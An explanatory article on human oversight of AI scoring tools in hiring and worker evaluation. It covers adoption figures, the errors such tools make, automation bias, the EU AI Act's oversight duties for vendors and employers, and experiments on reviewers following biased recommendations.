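# Human oversight of AI recommendations in hiring and worker evaluation

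## How AI recommendations enter hiring and worker evaluation

Many employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them choose among job applicants and judge how well their staff work. The software takes in data about a person, such as a CV or a log of completed calls, and produces a score, rank, label or suggestion. This output is a recommendation if it goes to someone who then decides. Human oversight means that people check these recommendations and have the power to reject them. In the European Union, these tools fall under the AI Act, a 2024 law that requires human oversight of high-risk uses. The European Commission's web page on the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

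AI recommendations in hiring and worker evaluation involve three parties. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, usually a vendor of HR software. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, usually the employer or a recruitment agency. The reviewer is the recruiter or manager who sees the recommendation and can accept or reject it.

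### How common the tools are

European employers use AI in hiring less than many applicants assume. AMOSA's *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (2026), a study for Swiss cantonal employment authorities, surveyed 663 employers in late 2025. It found that 13% used AI in recruitment, as did just under a quarter of those with 250 or more staff. Nearly all the employers using AI used it to write or improve job adverts. Only 3.6% of all employers screened applications with it, and 1.5% used it to support the hiring decision. The sample was not representative, and Switzerland is outside the EU. For Germany, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* reports a 2025 survey in which 18% of establishments regularly used AI for personnel work and another 7% were piloting it, but personnel work covers much more than selection.

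American figures are far higher. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that 90% of US employers use AI to sort and rank job seekers. This figure is weak evidence about Europe. However, counting firms probably understates how many European applicants encounter these tools, because large employers adopt them more often and receive more applications.

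Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that 19% of EU employees said in 2024 that a computer program monitors their performance, though such programs may not use AI. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, an average of 35% said their firms had software for evaluating workers, which also may not use AI. The German industry association Bitkom asked 602 companies specifically about AI, and 12% said they used it to assess work performance, according to its *Jedes siebte Unternehmen schreibt Arbeitszeugnisse mit KI* (2026).

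### One application, from upload to interview

Before anyone applies, a recruiter and the hiring manager (the head of the team with the vacancy) enter the job's requirements in the system. An applicant then uploads a CV and fills in a form. The software parses the CV by extracting its text and sorting it into fields such as employers, dates, qualifications and skills. People rarely look at the resulting record. If the parser drops a foreign diploma or misreads an unusual layout, every later step uses the faulty record.

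Scoring turns that record into a number. Depending on the product, a model either compares the record with the stated requirements or uses data on earlier applicants to estimate how well this one would do. Some employers add the results of an online test. The software then ranks everyone by score, and neither the scoring nor the ranking requires a person.

The cut-off is the rank or score below which applications normally go unread. A person at the employer or the provider chose it, perhaps long before the applicant applied, by deciding that recruiters would get, say, the top 50 applications or everyone above 70 points. Some employers receive no ranking. In the pipeline that Stanford HAI describes, an outside vendor receives the applications, uses its models to make predictions, and sends the employer one of two labels for each person, "recommend" or "do not recommend".

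The recruiter is usually the first person to look at an application, and only if it has cleared the cut-off. The recruiter opens the CV, often with the score beside it, and either follows the recommendation or departs from it, which is called an override. The hiring manager then chooses whom to invite from the recruiter's selection. At the interview, people ask the questions and form a judgement, although AI can prepare questions or help evaluate the answers; 3.8% of the employers in AMOSA's survey used it for such purposes. A manager then decides whom to hire.

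### A worker's performance score

Systems score current employees in a similar way, but from a continuous stream of data. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's research service, distinguishes two parts of this process, digital monitoring and algorithmic evaluation. Digital monitoring means using digital tools to collect and process information from people in order to influence and manage them. Algorithmic evaluation covers systems that automatically reward workers, compare them with one another or assign them tasks according to customer ratings. The brief finds algorithmic evaluation most common among clerical workers.

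In a call centre, the telephone system logs how many calls an employee completes and how long they last, and customers rate her afterwards. Software combines these figures into a weekly score and places her on a list with her colleagues. No manager has yet assessed her work, although someone chose what to count and how much weight to give it. Her team leader then sees the score, perhaps with a warning flag, and decides whether to praise her, coach her or start a formal procedure. In the OECD's survey of firms in six countries, 23% had tools to reward good performance and 14% had tools to sanction poor performance.

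The team leader has an advantage over the recruiter because she knows the employee. She may remember that a low-scoring week followed a change of shift or a run of difficult customers, whereas the recruiter has only the file. The stakes also differ, because a score can contribute to a dismissal.

### Two kinds of error

In a hypothetical vacancy, 400 people apply and 40 of them are suitable. The recruiter's tool puts 50 applicants above the cut-off, and 30 of those are suitable.

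| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 30 | 20 wrongly recommended | 50 |
| Below the cut-off | 10 missed | 340 | 350 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The 20 unsuitable people on the shortlist are wrongly recommended candidates, or false positives. The 10 suitable people below the cut-off are missed candidates, or false negatives.

By most standards this tool is useful. Fifty applications drawn at random would contain five suitable people on average, while the shortlist contains 30. Of the people on the shortlist, 60% are suitable (30 of 50), and 75% of the suitable applicants reach the shortlist (30 of 40). These shares are more informative than the tool's overall accuracy of 92.5% (370 of 400 applicants sorted correctly), because a tool that rejected everybody would still sort 360 applicants correctly, or 90%.

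Suppose that a recruiter reads only the shortlist and never makes a mistake. She removes all 20 wrongly recommended candidates and passes on the 30 good ones, but she still misses the 10 suitable candidates left off the list because she never opens their files. More care, training or time spent on the 50 shortlisted applications can't recover them. Reviewing only the shortlist can therefore identify at most 30 of the 40 suitable applicants, or three-quarters, and fewer if the recruiter wrongly rejects any of the 30.

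The two errors also differ in how easily employers notice them. A wrongly recommended candidate whom the recruiter doesn't catch may do badly in the interview or later in the job, where somebody will notice. A missed candidate is rejected and goes elsewhere. The employer's records then show a shortlist good enough to fill the post, but not that the 10 people the tool missed could also have filled it. An employer that judges its tool by the quality of the people it interviews therefore sees only the wrong recommendations, not the missed candidates.

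The missed candidates are also hard to find. They make up 10 of the 350 rejected applications, so a recruiter who read rejected files at random would find one missed candidate for every 35 files on average. Lowering the cut-off would put some of them on the shortlist, but it would also add more unsuitable people and give the recruiter more to read.

The example uses a fixed number of suitable applicants, 40, so that readers can count the errors. In a real vacancy, nobody knows the exact number, because suitability is a judgement and two experienced recruiters can disagree about the same CV. The employer therefore has to estimate the errors.

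### Two ways to misjudge a recommendation

Real recruiters make mistakes, and a recommendation can push them in either direction. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when there are signs that it is wrong. A recruiter with this bias sees a high score next to a CV that lacks an essential qualification, assumes the software detected something she missed, and passes the candidate on. Some of the 20 wrongly recommended candidates then get through the review.

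Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A recruiter who distrusts the tool, perhaps after one embarrassing recommendation, may reject people it rightly recommended, including some of the 30 suitable candidates.

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers depart from. It does not show whether they were right to do so. Suppose an AI shortlists 50 candidates, 20 of whom are unsuitable. A recruiter who removes those 20 has an override rate of 40% and passes on 30 suitable candidates. A recruiter who removes 20 suitable candidates instead has the same override rate, but passes on 10 suitable candidates and all 20 unsuitable ones.

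### Deciding a case and supervising a system

People can oversee a tool in two ways. They can decide each case themselves, so that nothing happens to an applicant until a person has reviewed the file and reached a decision. Or they can let the tool's output take effect automatically, while someone checks samples and statistics and can change the settings or switch the tool off. This supervision can be serious work, but no person decides the individual applicant's case.

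A single vacancy can involve both human and automated decisions. In the example, the recruiter decides 50 cases. The cut-off determines the outcome for the other 350 applicants, and a person can at most supervise it. If the employer said "a recruiter makes all our hiring decisions", that would be true for only one in eight applicants.

Employers do seem to confuse AI that supports human decisions with AI that makes them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. The data-protection test for meaningful involvement is whether a person really made the decision or only confirmed a machine's.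 According to the law firm Blake Morgan, in *When the computer says no*, many of these employers believed that AI was only supporting human decisions, while the ICO found minimal human involvement, above all in shortlisting. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so its evidence cannot show how common the problem is across the country. But one would expect the problem in shortlisting, because most applicants leave the process at that stage.

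### Why people review at all

The simplest reason for human oversight is that people can catch errors, though only in the files they open. A recruiter may know that a job at a small firm involved far more responsibility than its title suggests, or notice that the parser put a date in the wrong field.

Fairness is a separate concern, because a tool can make few errors overall and still put one group at a disadvantage. The usual measure is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The study described in the Stanford HAI article applied this threshold to 4 million applications for 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, all assessed by one vendor's tool. It found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool recommended their group at less than 80%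 of the rate of the most-recommended group. The disparity disappeared when all the positions were pooled, because high rates in some jobs cancelled out low rates in others. A recruiter who reads CVs one at a time is unlikely to notice such a pattern, so a supervisor has to compare the rates for each position.

The same researchers also found that when many employers used one vendor, people who applied for several positions screened by its tool were rejected from all of them more often than if each decision had been statistically independent. Data from an earlier study of 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms showed no such excess. That study did not focus on whether the firms used AI, so the comparison is suggestive at best. In principle, independent human judgement at each employer would give an applicant whom the tool underrates another chance, provided that a person reads the application.

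Review is also supposed to make someone answerable. Among managers who use such software, the concern the OECD recorded most often was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong (28%), followed by the inability to follow the software's logic (27%). The European Commission says that if nobody can find out why a hiring system produced a result, it is hard to tell whether it treated an applicant unfairly. A reviewer who has read the file can give reasons and correct a mistake. Merely clicking "confirm" doesn't help the applicant, and it leaves the reviewer to blame for a decision they had no real control over.

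The last reason would hold even if the tool made no mistakes. Applicants put effort into an application and may feel owed a human reader. In AMOSA's separate survey of 5,787 Swiss job seekers, many said they felt less valued when an employer used AI in recruitment, and about three-quarters wanted employers to be more open about using it. If human review is meant partly to show respect for applicants, reviewing only the shortlist fails to do that for the 350 people below the cut-off.

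## What the AI Act requires of the vendor and the employer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign suitable people to oversee it. Neither duty applies to hiring yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An employer that buys a recruiting tool now will probably still be using it then, so both articles already matter when it chooses a vendor.

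### Which tools the two articles cover

Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which in employment include filtering applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring staff, and informing decisions on promotion and dismissal. Providers and deployers outside the EU also fall under the Act when their system's output is used in the EU, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text. An American company that scores applicants for a job in Lyon would have to comply.

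Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, and the provider makes that assessment itself before launch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this exemption does not account for how people can rely too heavily on a tool, even one that its provider may describe as mere support for a human decision.

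The Article 6(3) exemption is narrower for recruiting tools than it looks, because it never covers a system that profiles people, and software that scores applicants on how well they are likely to perform will usually be profiling them. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, dated 19 May 2026, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class either, so a vendor can't avoid the duties by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final decision. Commission guidelines do not bind the courts, even in final form, but national authorities will probably follow them.

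### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the AI Act (the European Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

That purpose does not include the quality of the hire, though an employer might expect it to. In the example vacancy, the tool leaves 10 suitable candidates below the cut-off. The employer may regret losing all of them, but Article 14 covers the loss only if a right is at stake, for instance because the tool marks down people with foreign names. In hiring, the right most often at stake is protection from discrimination. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) argues that this protection is part of the purpose of oversight, even though the Act mentions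 fairness only five times and never defines it in its binding part.

Oversight must also be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A tool that rejects 350 applicants before anyone reads their files is more autonomous than one that adds notes to CVs a recruiter will read anyway, so it should need stronger measures.

Article 14(3) lets a vendor use either or both of two kinds of oversight measure. The vendor can build a measure into the product, such as a function that reopens a rejected application, or identify one for the employer to carry out, such as a monthly check of a sample of rejected files. In both cases, the vendor should identify the measures before it puts the system on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble. The employer's oversight therefore starts from the vendor's list. A vendor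 that sells its product on speed has little reason to make that list long, and employers would do well to ask for it before they sign a contract.

Article 14(4) then sets out five things that the system must enable the reviewer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under point (a), she must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it for anomalies. A recruiter should know which kinds of job the provider tested the tool on and what it handles badly, perhaps career breaks or unusual CV layouts. Without that knowledge, she may not suspect a problem when she sees a dozen foreign graduates at the bottom of the ranking.

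Under point (b), the reviewer must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Legislators singled out systems that give information or recommendations to people who then decide, such as a recruiting tool that produces a shortlist.

Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. A score of 82 could measure how closely a CV matches the stated requirements, how the applicant ranks against the others, or how well she is likely to do in the job. A recruiter who mistakes a keyword match for a forecast of performance will give it too much weight. The provider has to supply whatever the recruiter needs to tell which of these the score measures.

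Point (d) is the power to override. In any particular situation the reviewer must be able to disregard or reverse the output, or to decide not to use the system at all. For the 50 people on the shortlist this is easy, since the recruiter can simply reject someone the tool recommended. The 350 below the cut-off are harder. Their rejection is also an output, and a recruiter who has no way to open a rejected file has no way to reverse it. The most natural reading is that the software must let her reach those files. But point (d) gives her a power without obliging her to use it, and nothing in Article 14 requires a person to read every application. (Data-protection law has a separate test, meaningful human involvement, which an employer can fail even if it complies with the AI Act.)

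Point (e) requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This wording suits factory machinery better than software that ranks CVs. In recruitment, a sensible safe state would be one in which applications wait for a person and the software sends no automatic rejections. Stopping the tool doesn't help applicants if it only freezes the last ranking and the scheduled rejection emails still go out.

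The AI Act does not require a second recruiter to confirm a hiring decision. Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database.

### What the employer must organise

*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires the employer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the vendor's instructions. The employer must therefore carry out the oversight measures listed in those instructions. If they call for a monthly check of rejected files and the employer never does one, it is in breach even if no applicant has been harmed. Article 26(3) lets the employer organise its own staff and resources, so it can decide who does the check and when.

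The employer's central duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. In a recruiting department, competence means knowing both the tool and the job being filled. A data analyst who cannot tell a good nurse's CV from a mediocre one is not competent to review a shortlist of nurses. Employers can easily undermine the authority they grant on paper. A junior recruiter who may override the tool, but must write to her manager each time, has less authority than her job description suggests.

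"Support" is the vaguest of the four words. It plausibly includes working time, since even a trained and authorised reviewer can do little to check 50 files in 10 minutes, but Article 26 sets no minimum time per file or maximum caseload. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the Act only partly delivers on its aims, and one reason they give is that it has no rules on the duration of oversight or on how organisations should arrange it.

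Article 26(4) requires the employer, to the extent that it controls the input data, to make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. In hiring, the employer may control more of this data than it realises, because it writes the requirements that the tool compares with each CV and designs the application form. If a manager copies the requirements from an old advert that demanded a degree the job doesn't need, even a perfect model will mark down everyone without one, because the error is in the employer's input.

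The employer must also monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products) without undue delay. It must report a "serious incident" immediately, to the provider first. The definition in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that unlawfully disadvantages older applicants could qualify. An HR department that has never had to report a serious incident should settle in advance who would decide whether something is one.

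Finally, the employer must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as they are under its control. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. When the vendor hosts the software, the vendor may hold the logs, and the provider has its own duty to keep those under its control. An employer that wants to be able to show how its recruiters worked should therefore secure access to the logs by contract. The six-month minimum is also short, since a dispute over a rejection can easily last longer.

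Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and to tell applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them.

Public employers, and private organisations that provide public services, have to do more. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated text of Article 27, which requires them to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk hiring tool. They must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks, how they will carry out human oversight and what they will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. An ordinary private company doesn't have to do this for a recruiting tool, though the same headings would serve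 it well as a plan.

### What a breach can cost

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives the penalties as amended. A provider that breaches its obligations, including the one to comply with Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million. For an employer with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum is €60 million.

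For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two limits. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. For a firm with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is €600,000. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, and the lower limit again applies to smaller firms.

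These amounts are maximums, and in setting a fine, authorities must consider, among other things, how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, and what technical and organisational measures the company had in place. The last factor gives employers a reason to record how they set up their review. Most employers will deal with a national authority. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems directly, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but national authorities still supervise other companies that use them.

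### Who answers for a failed review

Suppose several of the 10 missed candidates in the example vacancy hold foreign diplomas, the parser dropped the diplomas from their records, and one of these candidates complains. Responsibility depends on what each party knew and did. If the provider knew of the weakness and left it out of the instructions, no recruiter could have been expected to look for it, and the provider has probably failed under Article 14(4)(a). If the provider described the problem in the instructions and told employers to check rejected applications from abroad, an employer that ignored the instructions has breached Article 26(1). If the employer arranged the check but gave it to an intern who had no power to reopen a file, it has breached Article 26(2).

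The recruiter might also have had the training, authority and time to review the recommendation, and still approved it without checking. The AI Act sets no fine for her, because Article 26 places its duties on the organisation that uses the system. Her employer may be able to discipline her under national employment law, and a discrimination claim would normally be against the employer. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act does not regulate liability directly, although its division of duties will influence who has to answer for harm. Accountability is one of their main reasons for human oversight, since nobody can hold software liable, but blaming an intern who could not reopen a file would not provide accountability.

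Under Article 25, as Eduverse reproduces it, an employer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case expressly includes general-purpose AI, so an HR department that sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs may well have taken on these duties. It would then have to comply with Article 14 as well as Article 26, and complete the documentation and conformity assessment required of providers. The original vendor would have to cooperate and disclose known limitations, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. It is less clear whether one recruiter who pastes ten CVs into a chatbot has changed its intended purpose, but a company can avoid the question by telling its recruiters not to do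 this.

### The dispute over automation bias

Legislators turned a finding from psychology into a legal requirement when they named automation bias in the binding text of Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias. The legislative record barely explains the choice. The term was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament had warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and had referred to experiments, but the final recitals don't include this explanation.

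Article 14 does not mention the opposite error, algorithm aversion, as when a recruiter removes 20 suitable candidates from the shortlist because she distrusts the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the text may reflect a preference for human autonomy, which makes rejecting good advice a lesser problem than following bad advice. They add that a provider that wants to be safe under Article 14(4)(b) has an incentive to make reviewers doubt the output, for instance with frequent warnings. Excessive doubt harms the employer and the applicants whom the tool rightly recommended.

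Their main criticism is of how the duties are divided. Over-reliance happens in the employer's workplace, and research links it to fatigue, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability for the result, and screen design. Of these, the provider controls the screen design and the instructions. Yet Article 14, which addresses the provider, is the only one of the two articles that mentions automation bias. Even with a well-designed interface, a recruiter may rely too heavily on the system if the employer assigns them 300 files a day.

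Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close this gap by interpretation. They argue that because legislators considered awareness of automation bias important enough to write into the Act, the "competence, training and support" that an employer owes its reviewers should include it. They call this reading plausible but not certain. An employer that trains its recruiters to operate the software but never mentions that people tend to defer to it would have a weak case that the recruiters had the necessary training.

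There is also disagreement about what "enabling awareness" requires. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must take measures that actually make over-reliance less likely. They reject the narrower reading, that a provider need only notify users with one sentence in the manual, because Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not make it effective. However, point (b) mentions only awareness, and some of the most useful measures, such as a lighter workload, reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

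Proving awareness is even harder, because it is a state of mind that a single decision almost never reveals. A recruiter who accepts a wrong recommendation may have deferred to the AI, or may have read the CV carefully and made the same mistake on her own. Showing a bias requires many decisions, ideally from an experiment, and re-enacting a company's recruitment for a court would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only realistic way to prove it for now. A psychologist could examine what the reviewers had been told about automation bias and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention.

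Even an expert needs some idea of what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider states that its tool keeps every group's selection rate at 80% or more of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get an interview. The women's selection rate is therefore 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. The reviewer may still judge the process fair. The threshold doesn't bind her, because EU non-discrimination law relies on context more than on a fixed statistic. She would also have good reason to hesitate before calling the process unfair, since inviting one more woman would have made the two rates equal. But if the provider, the employer and a court can each define fairness differently, it is hard to show that a reviewer made an error, and harder still to show that the tool caused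 it.

### The case that the duty is workable

Corrêa and colleagues accept most of these difficulties, including that overseers may rely too much on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. They still think that, from a regulator's point of view, an extra safeguard is better than none. They argue that human oversight can catch errors, make someone accountable, and take account of circumstances that a fixed standard ignores. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns of a learning disability, an undiagnosed mental health problem or difficulties at home. A similar case in recruiting would be an applicant who has an explanation for a two-year gap. Their argument supports having oversight but leaves open whether a legal duty can make that oversight effective.

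Article 26 provides a better argument. An inspector can establish that a recruiter had no training, that the software gave her no access to rejected files, or that the logs record 50 decisions in five minutes, without having to prove what the recruiter was thinking. Labour and product-safety inspectors already deal with organisational facts of this kind. Laux and Ruschemeier's own proposal for expert evidence relies on the same material. Regulators have also begun to turn the Act into practical guidance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline of more than 30 pages on human oversight under Article 14.

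The duty to create the conditions for a real review therefore looks enforceable, but it would be nearly impossible to enforce a guarantee that reviewers will not defer to the tool. An employer can meet every requirement an inspector can check and still have recruiters who approve whatever the tool recommends. The employer would have to test the recruiters' decisions to find out.

### The position in December 2026

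For hiring and worker evaluation, the amended Act applies in stages.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Now, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Provider's and employer's oversight duties (Articles 14 and 26) | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for systems on the market before that date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

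According to the European Union's amending regulation, the rules were delayed because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time. Data-protection, non-discrimination and other laws still apply in the meantime. Member states may also keep or adopt rules on AI at work that are more favourable to workers, and a separate EU directive covers people who work through digital platforms.

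Article 4 previously required providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, and the new text states that they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 99 sets no specific fine for breaching this duty, although member states can set their own penalties. Article 26(2) has not changed. From December 2027, it will require the people who review recommendations to have the competence and training needed for that task, so general staff training that satisfies Article 4 will not be enough for them.

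The rule on older systems could matter more than the delay. If a vendor lawfully sold even one unit of a recruiting tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy a tool in 2029 that was not designed for the human oversight Article 14 requires. The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers, so as worded it would also exempt a private employer from the Article 26 duties for such a tool.

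In practice, software updates will determine how long the exemption lasts. Recruiting tools change often, and a vendor that replaces its scoring model has arguably changed the design. The Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. That test is hard to apply to older tools, because many of them will never have had a conformity assessment. An employer that doesn't want to depend on how the test is applied can require the Article 14 abilities in its purchasing contract now.

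To compare selection rates by ethnic origin or disability, an employer needs data that EU law classes as especially sensitive. Article 4a, added by amendment, makes supervision easier by allowing deployers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The employer may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access to the data, not share them with any other party, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The article does not require employers to look for bias.

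Detailed guidance is still missing. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14, and on Articles 25 and 26. It sets no deadline, though a recital calls for compliance support to be in place "in due time".

Technical standards are meant to fill in much of what the Act leaves open. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the reference in its Official Journal. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment in Germany until October 2026 and, as a draft, gives no such presumption. It is addressed mainly to providers, so even the final version would shape the product more than it would settle how many files a recruiter can properly review in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards on oversight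 to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements develop with the evidence. They would hold employers as well as vendors to that research. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would give the best evidence, but expect the cost to deter legislators and standards bodies. As a cheaper alternative, they propose a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.

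## Estimating what reviewers do when the recommendation is biased

Two large experiments have measured how people respond when a hiring tool favours one group of applicants, with very different results. In the American experiment, participants mostly chose the applicants a biased tool recommended. In the European one, professionals paid little attention to the tool, whether it was biased or fair, and their own preferences still showed in their choices. An employer can't assume its own recruiters would match either result, but the two give a plausible range for how closely they would follow the tool. A short formula uses that range to estimate who gets selected.

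### Three picks from five résumés

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and obtained usable data from 528. Each participant completed four rounds of résumé screening. In each round, they read a short job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for the next stage. This allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate, which the researchers considered realistic. The study used 16 occupations, eight well paid (such as construction manager and nurse practitioner) and eight low-paid (such as housekeeper and usher).

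Four of the five candidates were about equally good. The researchers generated work histories with ChatGPT-4o, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the closest ratings for each job. They then added names and club memberships so that two of the four appeared to be White men and the other two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version of the experiment. The fifth résumé described experience in a different occupation. Anyone who chose that candidate was probably not paying attention, so the researchers discarded those rounds, 15% of the total. They also dropped some rounds because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 rounds to analyze.

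Without the fifth candidate, reviewers had to choose three people from two White and two non-White candidates. Every valid round therefore ended with two picks from one group and one from the other, and the researchers measured how often two of the three were White.

The researchers simulated the tool's recommendations. Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three rounds, which came in random order, the tool was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. A neutral tool recommended one White and one non-White candidate. A severely biased tool recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers had three language models screen résumés, then copied the models' average preference for White candidates or reversed it.

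The table gives the share of rounds in which White candidates came out ahead, in the tool's recommendations and in the participants' choices.

| Tool's advice | Well-paid jobs: tool | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: tool | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
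| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severely favours non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. The gap between 41.4% and 53.7% for low-paid jobs was not statistically significant, which indicates how imprecise the individual figures are. Under moderate bias, participants' choices closely matched the tool's, with no significant difference. Participants resisted measurably only when the bias was severe, and even then the favoured group had the majority in 85% to 91% of rounds.

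The 90% is a share of rounds, not of the people selected. If White candidates take two of the three places in 90.4% of rounds and one place in the rest, they get about 63% of all places. Their share could not exceed 67%, because every valid round included at least one non-White pick. The effect on an individual candidate is still large. Across all these rounds, a White candidate had a 95% chance of selection and an equally qualified non-White candidate had a 55% chance, a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. Under moderate bias in favour of White candidates for well-paid jobs, the ratio was 0.71. Both ratios are below the US warning threshold of 0.8.

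The participants weren't necessarily careless. Since the four serious candidates were equally qualified, following the tool didn't lower the quality of their choices, and someone who saw no difference between the candidates could reasonably use its advice to break the tie. They also couldn't easily have noticed the bias, because each participant saw only one severely biased round, and two recommended candidates who are both White aren't enough to reveal a pattern. The experiment therefore shows how easily bias gets past a reviewer who has no particular reason to object, but not that she would accept an unsuitable candidate because a tool recommended him.

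### The 13% effect, and what made no difference

Participants also took an implicit association test, some before the screening and some after. In this test, people sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can, and their reaction times indicate which ideas they associate, in this case race and social status. Employers often use such tests in unconscious bias training.

Taking the test first seemed to make choices less stereotyped. For well-paid jobs, participants who had already taken it favoured Black candidates 13.0% more and Hispanic candidates 12.7% more. For low-paid jobs, they favoured Asian candidates 12.6% less. Wilson and colleagues suggest that such training could make people more resistant to biased AI, but the evidence is weak. There was a significant interaction between task order and job status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect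 was also not specific to rounds with biased advice. An employer might try such a test as a cheap addition to training, but should not count on it as a safeguard.

Whether the non-White candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic made no significant difference. Participants' scores on the association test did not help predict their choices, nor did their stated beliefs about race and status, their hiring experience, or how much they had heard about AI in recruitment. The result for experience is weak evidence about professional recruiters, however, because participants most often reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing people.

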